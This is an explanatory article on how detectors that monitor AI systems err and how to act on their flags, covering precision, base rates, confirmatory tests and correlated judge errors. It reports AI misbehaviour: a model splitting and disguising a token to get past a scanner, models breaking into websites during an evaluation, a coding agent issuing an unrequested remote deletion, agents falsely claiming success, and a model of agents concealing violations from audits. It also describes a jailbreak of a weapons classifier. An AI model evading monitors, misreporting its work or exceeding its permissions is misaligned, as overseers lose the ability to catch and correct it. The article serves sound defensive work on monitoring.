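# Error rates of detectors that monitor AI systems, and how to respond to what they flag

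## What monitoring detectors do and how their errors are counted

Companies that build or run AI systems use detectors to monitor them. A detector, or monitor, is a program, model or procedure that checks an AI system's outputs, actions or internal activity and flags some of them as suspect. A flag may apply to one answer, one command or a whole transcript. A transcript records a session's messages, tool calls (the model's requests to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page), results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. Some detectors look for users who want help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon. Others look for misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as deleting files nobody told it to delete or cheating on a task it cannot complete.

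Every detector misses some misbehaviour and flags some innocent behaviour. How an organisation should act on a flag depends on how often its detector makes each kind of error, and practice is still unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with more than 250 participants. Participants complained of a lack of standards, and one found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

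### From a command to a decision

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by running commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that approves commands in the user's place, and gives cases from the company's incident log. In one, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the branches that matched.

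In auto mode, a fixed list first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because version control keeps them open to review. A command to delete something on a remote server goes to the detector, a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, since a persuasive one could sway the verdict, and the tool results, since an attacker can plant instructions in them. On the first pass, the detector answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. It reviews the same input again, this time with written reasoning, only if the first pass flags the command. This second pass is a confirmatory test, which is a second and usually slower, more accurate check on items that a first detector flagged.

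Anthropic would want this command flagged because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A flagged command does not run. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to review and decide whether the work continues.

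Review can also come much later. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model regraded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score is needed because the same deletion can be misbehaviour or something the user requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent.

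### What the different detectors read

A text classifier examines the words in a text. The simplest kind checks them against a list of forbidden strings, which can easily flag harmless text. In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a test of ways to catch cheating coding agents, one rule flagged a Python variable called "nc" because a networking tool has the same name. Most text classifiers are models that developers train on labelled examples. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The first version examined users' prompts and the model's answers separately. Attackers got round it by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. A classifier that examined the prompt and answer together cut successful attacks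 by more than half in human testing, but needed 50% more computing power.

An activation probe monitors a model using the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, describes probes that are small classifiers over the activity at one layer of the network. Running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using another language model to make the same judgment. The probe returns a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers a countermeasure. A combined system that relied on the probe at extreme scores and passed the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases, to a language model made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

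An LLM judge is a language model instructed to read a transcript and score it for misbehaviour. The judge in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) receives the task, the history so far and the operator's rules for the agent, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares a simple yes or no with a verdict with quoted evidence, which at least gives a human reviewer something to check. Designers also choose how much the judge reads. The options in *ScopeJudge* (2026) run from a single proposed tool call, which takes little compute, to the full transcript up to that point.

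Checking each step separately takes less compute than reading the whole run, but it can miss a violation spread across steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked one of the company's models from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole string never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire run.

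In the same incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. A chain-of-thought reader looks for such statements. It is usually an LLM judge that also receives the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, and it depends on the model writing down its intentions. Anthropic treats it as a complement to detectors that read actions. Those detectors can stop a harmful command even when the model has concealed its motive, while a chain-of-thought reader can pick up a bad motive behind commands that look harmless.

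### Before delivery or afterwards

Any of these detectors can run at either of two points. A blocking detector runs before the user receives the answer or before the agent's command takes effect, so it has to be fast and can use only the session so far. A reviewing detector reads sessions afterwards, when it can see the outcome and spend more time on each, but it is too late to prevent what the agent did. OpenAI's monitor falls between the two because it follows a session in progress and can pause it.

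Large developers do both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers on the inputs and outputs of released models, and offline monitoring that the company has extended to most of its internal use of agents. A review can come months after the event. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's sweep picked out 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, about 2% of the total, and in August turned up an incident from January. The detection window is the time during which misbehaviour can still be detected. For prevention it ends when the harm is done, and for investigation it ends when the evidence is gone. By August, the window for preventing the January incident had been closed for months, but the incident could still be investigated.

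### The two-by-two table

Researchers measure a detector by running it on items whose true status they already know and sorting the results into four cells. For example, the test in *Truthgate* included 55 runs in which a coding agent cheated on its task and 202 in which it did not. A keyword detector with access to the full record produced these results:

| | Bad (agent cheated) | Innocent | Total |
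|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 23 |
| Not flagged | 42 (false negatives) | 192 (true negatives) | 234 |
| Total | 55 | 202 | 257 |

All the usual rates come from this table:

- The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of bad items that the detector flags: 13 of 55, or 24%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of bad items that it misses: 42 of 55, or 76%.
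- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags: 10 of 202, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad: 13 of 23, or 57%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, flagged or not: 55 of 257, or 21%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This detector flagged 5% of the innocent runs, which is its false-positive rate, but 43% of its flags were wrong, so its precision was 57%. Precision depends on the base rate of misbehaviour as well as on the detector, and it falls when misbehaviour is rare.

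An LLM judge given the same runs flagged all 55 cheating runs and 5 of the 202 others, a precision of 92%. It disagreed with the keyword detector on 42 of the cheating runs. Each of these is a discordant result, meaning that two detectors, or a detector and another source of evidence, disagree about the same item.

The judge's five "false" flags all pointed at something the agent really did. In three, the agent had adapted its code to pass a faulty test that contradicted the task description, and in the other two it had tried to install a software package. Whether these flags count as errors depends on what the researchers meant by "bad", which someone has to decide. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three annotators label each of 200 sampled cases and used the majority label. LLM judges agreed strongly with the annotators on matters such as which files an agent had read, but had trouble judging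 whether it had followed its instructions across a long log.

Nobody has the full table of correct and incorrect decisions for live traffic. Reviewers who read only flagged items can work out precision, but they can't count the misses, which are among the items the detector passed. Rao and colleagues list a lack of labels among the barriers to monitoring, because after deployment labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

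### Moving the threshold

Many detectors return a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. In an invented example of ten transcripts, four are bad, with scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and six are innocent, with scores of 7, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0.

| Flag scores above | Bad items flagged | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 100% |
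| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 67% |

No threshold classifies all ten transcripts correctly, because one bad transcript scores lower than two innocent ones. Only a better detector could fix that. Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a detector ranks items, regardless of the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the bad transcript scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

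Ranking matters a good deal when reviewers can't read every flag. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no LLM judge scored above 0.65, while simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83. For the same amount of human reading, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

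Anthropic's two-pass detector shows the trade-off on real data. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut the share of benign actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The benign figures come from 10,000 real tool calls and the dangerous ones from 52 actions, so one more miss would raise the miss rate by about two percentage points.

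The choice of test items matters even more. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports that the same product missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) in an outside stress test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The two figures can both be right, but neither gives the miss rate for another company's traffic.

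### What each error costs

A miss leaves harm unchecked and adds to a record of monitoring without alarms, which people may later cite as evidence of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On his reading, Anthropic argues in part that its automated monitoring of transcripts would reveal a model that was seriously misbehaving. He replies that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, leading to three break-ins at real websites, and that the company did not notice until a large retrospective review.

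A false alarm does less harm than a miss, but there can be a great many false alarms. The first Constitutional Classifiers made Anthropic's model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A later version reduced this to 0.05%, or about 500 refusals per million harmless queries. The developers of the Gemini probes weighted false alarms most heavily when they scored their designs.

False alarms also wear reviewers out. Claude Code's old approval prompts in effect flagged nearly every command, though most were harmless, and users approved 97% of the prompts. When Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had a conflict of interest, since it was comparing its own product with human review, but that doesn't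 easily explain the decline within sessions.

A false positive can do the most harm when it causes an innocent user to lose access to a service. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found little public information on how developers respond to policy violations, or on whether they give reasons and allow appeals.

### What overseers can do with a flag

The possible responses run from ones that barely disturb anybody to ones that are hard to take back.

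- Log the flag and let the session continue. Even this can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off blocking and, along with it, the recording of flagged traffic, so no reviewer ever received it.
- Block the answer or the action. In auto mode a mistaken block usually costs the agent one more attempt, because it learns the reason and can try another way.
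- Reroute the request to another model, for instance a more restricted one, so that an innocent user still gets an answer.
- Pause the agent. OpenAI's monitor halts the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.
- Send the item to a human reviewer.
- Suspend the user's account.
- Notify an authority. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked the US Congress to make prompt written notice compulsory when a model circumvents security controls. As The Next Web points out, such duties begin when a company knows what happened, so one that is slow to read its flags will also be slow to report.

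## How likely a flag is to be right: the calculation

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a detector's precision from its true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate.

### A million transcripts

Flags come partly from bad items and partly from innocent ones. As shares of all traffic:

true flags = base rate × true-positive rate

false flags = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

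precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The detector catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 98 true flags and, from the 999,900 innocent transcripts, 49,995 false ones. So 98 of 50,093 flags are right, which is about 0.2%, or one in 511. The same detector does much better where misbehaviour is common:

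| Base rate | Bad transcripts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 16.5% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 68.5% |

Treating the 98% as the chance that a flag is right is the base-rate fallacy. To avoid it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict harmful behaviour, recomputes each monitor's precision at a base rate chosen to match deployment.

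The rule is easier to use in odds, the ratio of bad items to innocent ones. A flag multiplies the odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 98 ÷ 5 = 19.6, whatever the base rate. In the first row, odds of 1 to 9,999 become odds of about 1 to 510. A flagged transcript in that row is about twenty times as likely to be bad as one drawn at random, but it is still probably innocent because bad transcripts are so rare. About 1 in 475,000 of the transcripts that the detector passes is bad.

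Catching more of the bad transcripts would barely help, because a detector that caught all 100 would add only two true flags to the 50,093. To make half the flags right, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.01%, which is roughly the base rate. Alternatively, the developer could run a second test on the flagged transcripts, which would again multiply the odds that a flag is right.

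*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a detector's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision on live traffic, because whoever builds the benchmark decides what share of its items are bad, and that share is usually far higher than in deployment. The same is true of F1, a common score that averages precision and the true-positive rate. The LLM judge in the *Truthgate* test had a precision of 92% when 21% of the runs were bad. With the same error rates, its precision would be 29% at a base rate of 1% and 0.4% at a base rate of one in 10,000.

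The error rate also depends on whether one counts calls or sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports a probe that caught 31 of 38 tool calls in which an agent leaked information, and flagged 5.5% of the calls in sessions where the agent had refused to leak. Of all the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. Because a session contains many calls, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% per call led to at least one flag in 59% of the refusing sessions. An operator can use such a detector to select single calls for review, but halting the whole session at the first flag would stop most of the sessions in which the agent had refused to leak.

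### When a flag is worth an inquiry

A precision of 0.2% does not settle whether anybody should look. That depends on what a miss costs compared with a needless inquiry. Let p be the chance that an item is bad, given everything the detector reported about it. Letting the item pass costs, on average, p times the cost of a miss. Investigating it costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a needless inquiry. The operator should investigate when the first amount is larger, that is, when

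p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a needless inquiry ÷ cost of a miss

In the million-transcript case the left side is 1 to 510, so the flags are worth reading only if a miss is more than 510 times as bad as a needless inquiry. That may well be true of missing a stolen credential or help with a weapon, but not of missing a badly drafted email.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) illustrates the rule with an imagined customer-service system in which 2% of replies contain an error. It assumes that a miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, so a miss costs 119 times as much. At those costs, the operator in the million-transcript case would leave the flags unread, because ignoring one costs about 10 cents on average and checking it costs about 42. The same operator should check every flag if the base rate is 1%, and the break-even base rate is about one in 2,300. The paper's own calculation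 covered monitors on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and the best threshold and combination of monitors changed with both the cost ratio and the base rate. Because the costs were assumed, only the method carries over to other systems.

The same inequality determines where to set the threshold. An operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as items scoring just below it still satisfy the inequality. Average precision across all flagged items is the wrong guide, because items just above the threshold are normally less likely to be bad than flagged items as a whole. The average can therefore look acceptable long after the lowest-scoring flags have stopped being worth reading.

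The rule also assumes that an inquiry prevents the whole loss. If most of the damage is done before anyone looks, the loss counted for a miss should include only the part that an inquiry could still prevent.

Some losses are hard to quantify. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two thresholds for a guard on an agent's actions: one that minimises the total loss from errors, and one that gives the fewest false alarms while missing no dangerous actions. The second avoids estimating how bad a disaster would be, but it depends heavily on the test set, which held 125 hand-labelled actions. Even if all 83 actions labelled as needing approval or blocking count as dangerous, missing none of them is compatible with a true miss rate of 3.6%.

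Reviewers' time often limits the acceptable false-positive rate before costs do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier set-up in which human reviewers could read only 2% of an agent's runs, and the benchmark also uses review capacity to set the false-positive rate. If reviewers could read 2% of a million transcripts, they could check 20,000 of the 50,093 flags. Picking flags at random, they would find about 39 of the 98 bad transcripts among them. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar result in an economic model of a regulator. When too few people are available to review what AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as how much the regulator detects, and partial spending on detection can produce a backlog instead of deterrence.

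Raising the threshold shortens the queue, but even the highest usable threshold flags every transcript with the top score. If an LLM judge gives that score to 3% of innocent transcripts, the false-positive rate can't fall below 3% unless nothing is flagged.

### Recovering the base rate from the flagged share

All of this needs a base rate, which nobody observes directly in live traffic. What an operator does observe is the flagged share, the fraction of all items that the detector flags. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that works back from one to the other. The flagged share is the sum of the true and false flags:

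flagged share = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the million-transcript case, the flagged share is 5.0093%. Subtracting 5% leaves 0.0093%, and dividing that by 0.93 gives 0.01%, the correct answer. The formula fails when the two rates are equal because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, a test that is as likely to flag an innocent case as a real one gives no information about the number of real ones.

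It can fail badly long before that point. Suppose the developer has measured the false-positive rate as 4.9% when it is really 5%. The estimate rises from 100 bad transcripts in a million to 1,174, about twelve times too many. If the developer has measured 5.1%, the estimate is minus 976. Where misbehaviour is common, the same slips do little harm:

| True base rate | Flagged share | Estimate using 4.9% | Estimate using 5.1% |
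|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.12% | −0.10% |
| 1% | 5.93% | 1.11% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 14.30% | 10.10% | 9.90% |

In the first row, the 98 true flags add very little to the nearly 50,000 false ones. To measure the false-positive rate with a margin of error no bigger than that small increase, the developer would need about 21 million labelled innocent transcripts, far more than the million under study.

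Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran AI auditors on labelled transcripts at a 5% false-positive rate. They concluded that the auditors were unsuited to catching nearly every case of bad behaviour but extremely useful for estimating how common it is on average. That is plausible for behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten, but if it occurs in one out of 10,000, a 5% false-positive rate makes the average as hard to estimate as the individual cases are to find.

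*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the judged items and the human-labelled ones. The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's error rates and tried to recover the models' true win rates on the rest. The uncorrected win rates were off for all six models. The correction brought the average error close to zero, but the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points.

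They found that the correction remains unbiased when the labelled set has a different base rate from live traffic, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Error rates measured on a labelled set may therefore apply to live traffic, even though the judge's precision on that set doesn't.

Lee and colleagues also compared the judge-based estimate with one that uses only human labels. On Chatbot Arena, the human-only estimate was better for every judge tested. Using a judge helps when the judge is accurate and the base rate is near one half. By their formula, a judge that is right about 95% of bad items and 95% of innocent ones beats human labelling alone only at base rates between about 6% and 94%, even if it can read unlimited items. Most of the misbehaviour that worries overseers is probably rarer than 6%.

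When there are few labelled examples, corrected estimates can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to count recommended items that don't exist in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's rate of correct negative verdicts was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a false-positive rate of 3.2% from three errors in 94 items and set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below that rate. With so little data, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the cut-off is very uncertain.

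Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticized surveys of COVID-19 antibodies because the usual correction treats a test's error rates as known when researchers have only estimated them. Accounting for that uncertainty can change a finding. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a measured difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, and the interval then included zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. It reports the corrected violation rate only as a sensitivity analysis, beside a lower bound built from violations that a program can verify. Limiting the corrected rate to that role seems right when labels are scarce.

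When events are rare, it is better to apply the correction to a subset where they are more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, which occur in about one report in a thousand. A first stage picked out likely reports, and 78% of these were real cases, so a small error in the false-positive rate no longer overwhelmed the count. An operator could do the same with transcripts flagged by a first detector that takes little compute. The estimate would then cover only what that detector caught, and the operator would have to estimate its misses separately, such as by checking a random sample of the items it did not flag.

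No correction works for a detector that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and ignored the LLM judge's scores. Its true-positive and false-positive rates for these defects were therefore both about zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

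### How many labelled items a claimed rate needs

Developers like to report that a detector raised no false alarms in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many innocent items were in the test. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 3 ÷ n when n is more than about 30. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen.

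Finding no false alarms in 6,000 innocent items therefore supports only the claim that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, at 95% confidence. In the million-transcript case, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 false flags and 98 true ones, a precision of 16%. To support the claim that at least half the flags are right, a developer would need about 30,600 innocent items with no false alarms. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a more extreme case from medicine, in which a test for a very rare condition produced no false positives in 13,000 trials. Given the 95% limits on the false-positive rate, the precision of the first positive result could be anywhere between 1.7% and 100%.

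The same arithmetic applies to misses, but bad items are much harder to collect. A detector has to catch 60 out of 60 bad items before its developer can claim a true-positive rate above 95%. Once errors occur, the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 innocent items, and measuring it to within a tenth of a point takes about 180,000. Anthropic's two-pass detector missed 17% of the 52 actions it was tested on, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

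These sample sizes are valid only if the items are independent. The flags in *Pre-Crime for Agents* clustered in the same sessions, so 6,000 tool calls from 200 sessions provide much less information than 6,000 calls from 6,000 sessions. The sample sizes are also valid only if somebody would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, applies that condition to the rule of three, because a count of zero means little unless you know how thoroughly the researchers looked.

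The same arithmetic shows that random audits are good for discovering widespread problems but poor for finding rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether staff still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, it takes about 46,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have the same chance of finding a case.

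### When the monitored system responds to monitoring

Every formula so far treats the detector's error rates as fixed, but they may shift when the mix of traffic changes. The problem is more serious if the monitored system conceals its misbehaviour because it is being monitored, since a true-positive rate measured on unconcealed misbehaviour doesn't apply to concealed misbehaviour.

The economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this case in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* An agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider (the company running the agent) commits in advance to auditing at random and sets the penalty for being caught. Agents differ in how much they stand to gain.

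More auditing deters some agents, as in ordinary models of law enforcement. But the agents that still commit violations have more reason to hide them, so the chance of catching one of these agents can fall. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider audits 10% of sessions and finds the evidence in 90% of the violations it examines. It catches 9% of violations. If it doubles the audits to 20% of sessions, but the remaining violators hide well enough that it finds the evidence in only 30% of the violations it examines, it catches 6%.

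In the model, auditing can deter every agent only if evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether it faces an audit, and the provider can scale the penalty beyond the loss of the task's reward. The required audit rate is the agent's net gain from the violation, divided by the chance that an audit finds the evidence, divided by the penalty. With a gain of 1, evidence that survives half the time and a penalty of 100, auditing 2% of sessions is enough. If the penalty is only the loss of the 1 point the agent hoped to gain, the required rate is 200%, so even auditing every session would not deter the agent.

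If an agent can erase the evidence and still gain from the violation, no penalty or audit rate will deter every agent. The provider then has to make concealment harder or make violations less attractive, for instance by giving credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution. Rare audits with severe penalties give the agent the most reason to find out which sessions the provider will audit.

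This is theory, from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the odds of an audit and weighs them against its gains. They note that a penalty written into a training objective might not change how a real agent ranks its actions, and that the agent may give up nothing by hiding when it uses the provider's computers to do it. They derive conditions under which the catch rate falls but do not estimate how often AI agents meet them.

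If agents do respond this way, the corrected estimate of the base rate will be too low. Suppose the true base rate is 1%, and concealment halves the true-positive rate of the detector above from 98% to 49% while the operator keeps using the old figure. Flags fall from 59,300 to 54,400 in a million, and the estimated base rate drops from 1% to 0.47%, even though the agents misbehave as often as before. An operator looking only at the flagged share could not tell this from successful deterrence.

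## Second tests and detection windows: what theory and laboratory practice show

Drug-testing laboratories face much the same problem as the operator in the million-transcript case. Most workplace samples are clean, and somebody can lose a job over a wrong result. Laboratories therefore run a confirmatory test on samples that screen positive, and they have rules about how long to keep the evidence.

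### How laboratories confirm a positive

A laboratory first runs an immunoassay, a quick and cheap test in which antibodies bind to a drug or its metabolite (what the body turns the drug into). The antibodies sometimes bind to other molecules too, and this cross-reaction can cause a false positive. *A Case of Esmolol-Induced False-Positive Amphetamine Urine Drug Test* describes a heart drug that had this effect and cites a retrospective study in which 389 of 3,571 samples, about 11%, screened positive for amphetamines or ecstasy but were negative on a more accurate test. *Residents' Knowledge regarding Recreational Drug Screening Immunoassays at a Swiss Hospital Group* reports that cross-reactions are common with amphetamines and very unlikely with the cocaine metabolite, so the false-positive rate depends on the drug.

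The more accurate test is mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by the masses of their fragments. It costs more and takes longer, so laboratories normally save it for samples that screened positive. Under US rules for federal workplace drug testing (Federal Register, 2023), a laboratory can report a drug as positive only if both tests are positive.

The confirmatory cutoff is often lower than the screening cutoff. The Federal Register's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) sets the screening and confirmatory cutoffs at 150 and 100 nanograms per millilitre for the cocaine metabolite, 50 and 15 for the marijuana metabolite, and 500 and 250 for amphetamines. The screening immunoassay can respond to several related molecules at once, while the confirmatory mass spectrometry measures each one separately, so the same urine can give a lower reading on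 the confirmatory test. With equal cutoffs, that test would reject some true positives. An operator with two AI detectors has a similar reason not to use the same threshold for both.

Yurekli and Beginoglu (2026), in *Comparison of Immunoassay Results near Cutoff Values with LC-MS/MS*, ran both tests on 110 urine samples from people on probation in Turkey:

| | Both positive | Only immunoassay positive | Only mass spectrometry positive | Immunoassay precision |
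|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 12 | 24 | 4 | 33% |
| Opioids | 6 | 28 | 8 | 18% |
| Cannabinoids | 0 | 0 | 24 | no flags |

They chose samples in which at least one drug reading fell within 20% of its cutoff, so these are not the error rates of routine testing. The cannabis row shows a limit of any confirmatory test. The immunoassay had passed all 24 of those samples, so a laboratory following the usual procedure would not have sent any of them for confirmation.

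The US rules are stricter about false positives than about misses. To keep its certificate, a laboratory must report no false positives on inspectors' test samples, but it needs to identify only 90% of the drugs in them. Each batch must also include a control that looks to the analysts like any donor's sample. An AI operator could similarly insert labelled transcripts into live traffic and check whether its detectors classify them correctly.

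### A second test on the million transcripts

In the million-transcript case, the first detector raised 98 true flags and 49,995 false ones. A confirmatory test that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would leave 88 true flags and 500 false ones, raising precision from 0.2% to 15%. The two tests would catch 88% of the bad transcripts, down from 98% for the first detector alone. The confirmatory test multiplies the odds that a flag is true by 90 (90% divided by 1%), from 1 to 510 to about 1 to 5.7.

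If a person needs five minutes per flag, reading only the confirmed flags takes 49 hours, compared with about 4,200 hours for all the original flags.

These figures depend on the confirmatory test's 1% false positive rate, which a developer can easily measure on the wrong transcripts. The only innocent transcripts the test receives are those the first detector has already flagged. Many of these will be odd cases, such as a security researcher discussing malware or an agent deleting files at the user's request, and a second detector may well flag them for the same reason. If it wrongly confirms 20% of the false flags, 9,999 remain alongside the 88 true ones, and precision is 0.9%.

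A developer could truthfully report a 1% false-positive rate for the confirmatory test and still get this result. At that rate, the test wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent transcripts. If all of them are among the 49,995 that the first detector wrongly flags, the confirmatory test confirms 20% of the false flags. A test whose false positives overlap this completely would need a false-positive rate of 0.05% to match an independent test with a rate of 1%.

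The developer can measure the overlap with few labels by running the confirmatory test on 100 transcripts that the first detector wrongly flagged. An independent test would confirm about one of them, while the overlapping test would confirm about 20.

### How often detectors share errors

Much of the independence between a laboratory's first and second tests comes from using a different method. Under the Federal Register rules, two positives from the same colour test justify only a verdict of "invalid" for most of the chemicals that people add to urine to hide drugs. To report the sample as "adulterated", the laboratory must find the chemical with a different method. However, it may take simple measurements such as acidity twice with the same kind of meter.

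Asking another language model changes the method much less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using items that were each labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. The overlap persisted when the researchers changed the prompts and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

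*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture did so more often, which suggests choosing a second detector from another company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested judges on people's preferences between answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two studies used different tasks, so both could be right, but a detector from another provider may still repeat the first one's errors. The 2025 study also found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, so upgrading both detectors could make them less independent.

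Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models" on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models' shared training, conventions missing from the written criteria, or disagreement among the human graders. If the criteria are unclear, replacing the judge won't remove the error.

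*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gives the example closest to AI monitoring. Its word-frequency classifier and its best LLM judge each caught some false claims of success that the other missed, and their scores correlated at 0.41. Yet a weighted average of the two raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. All the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, so adding more judges would repeat the mistake. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20–25% of verdicts for both classifiers and judges.

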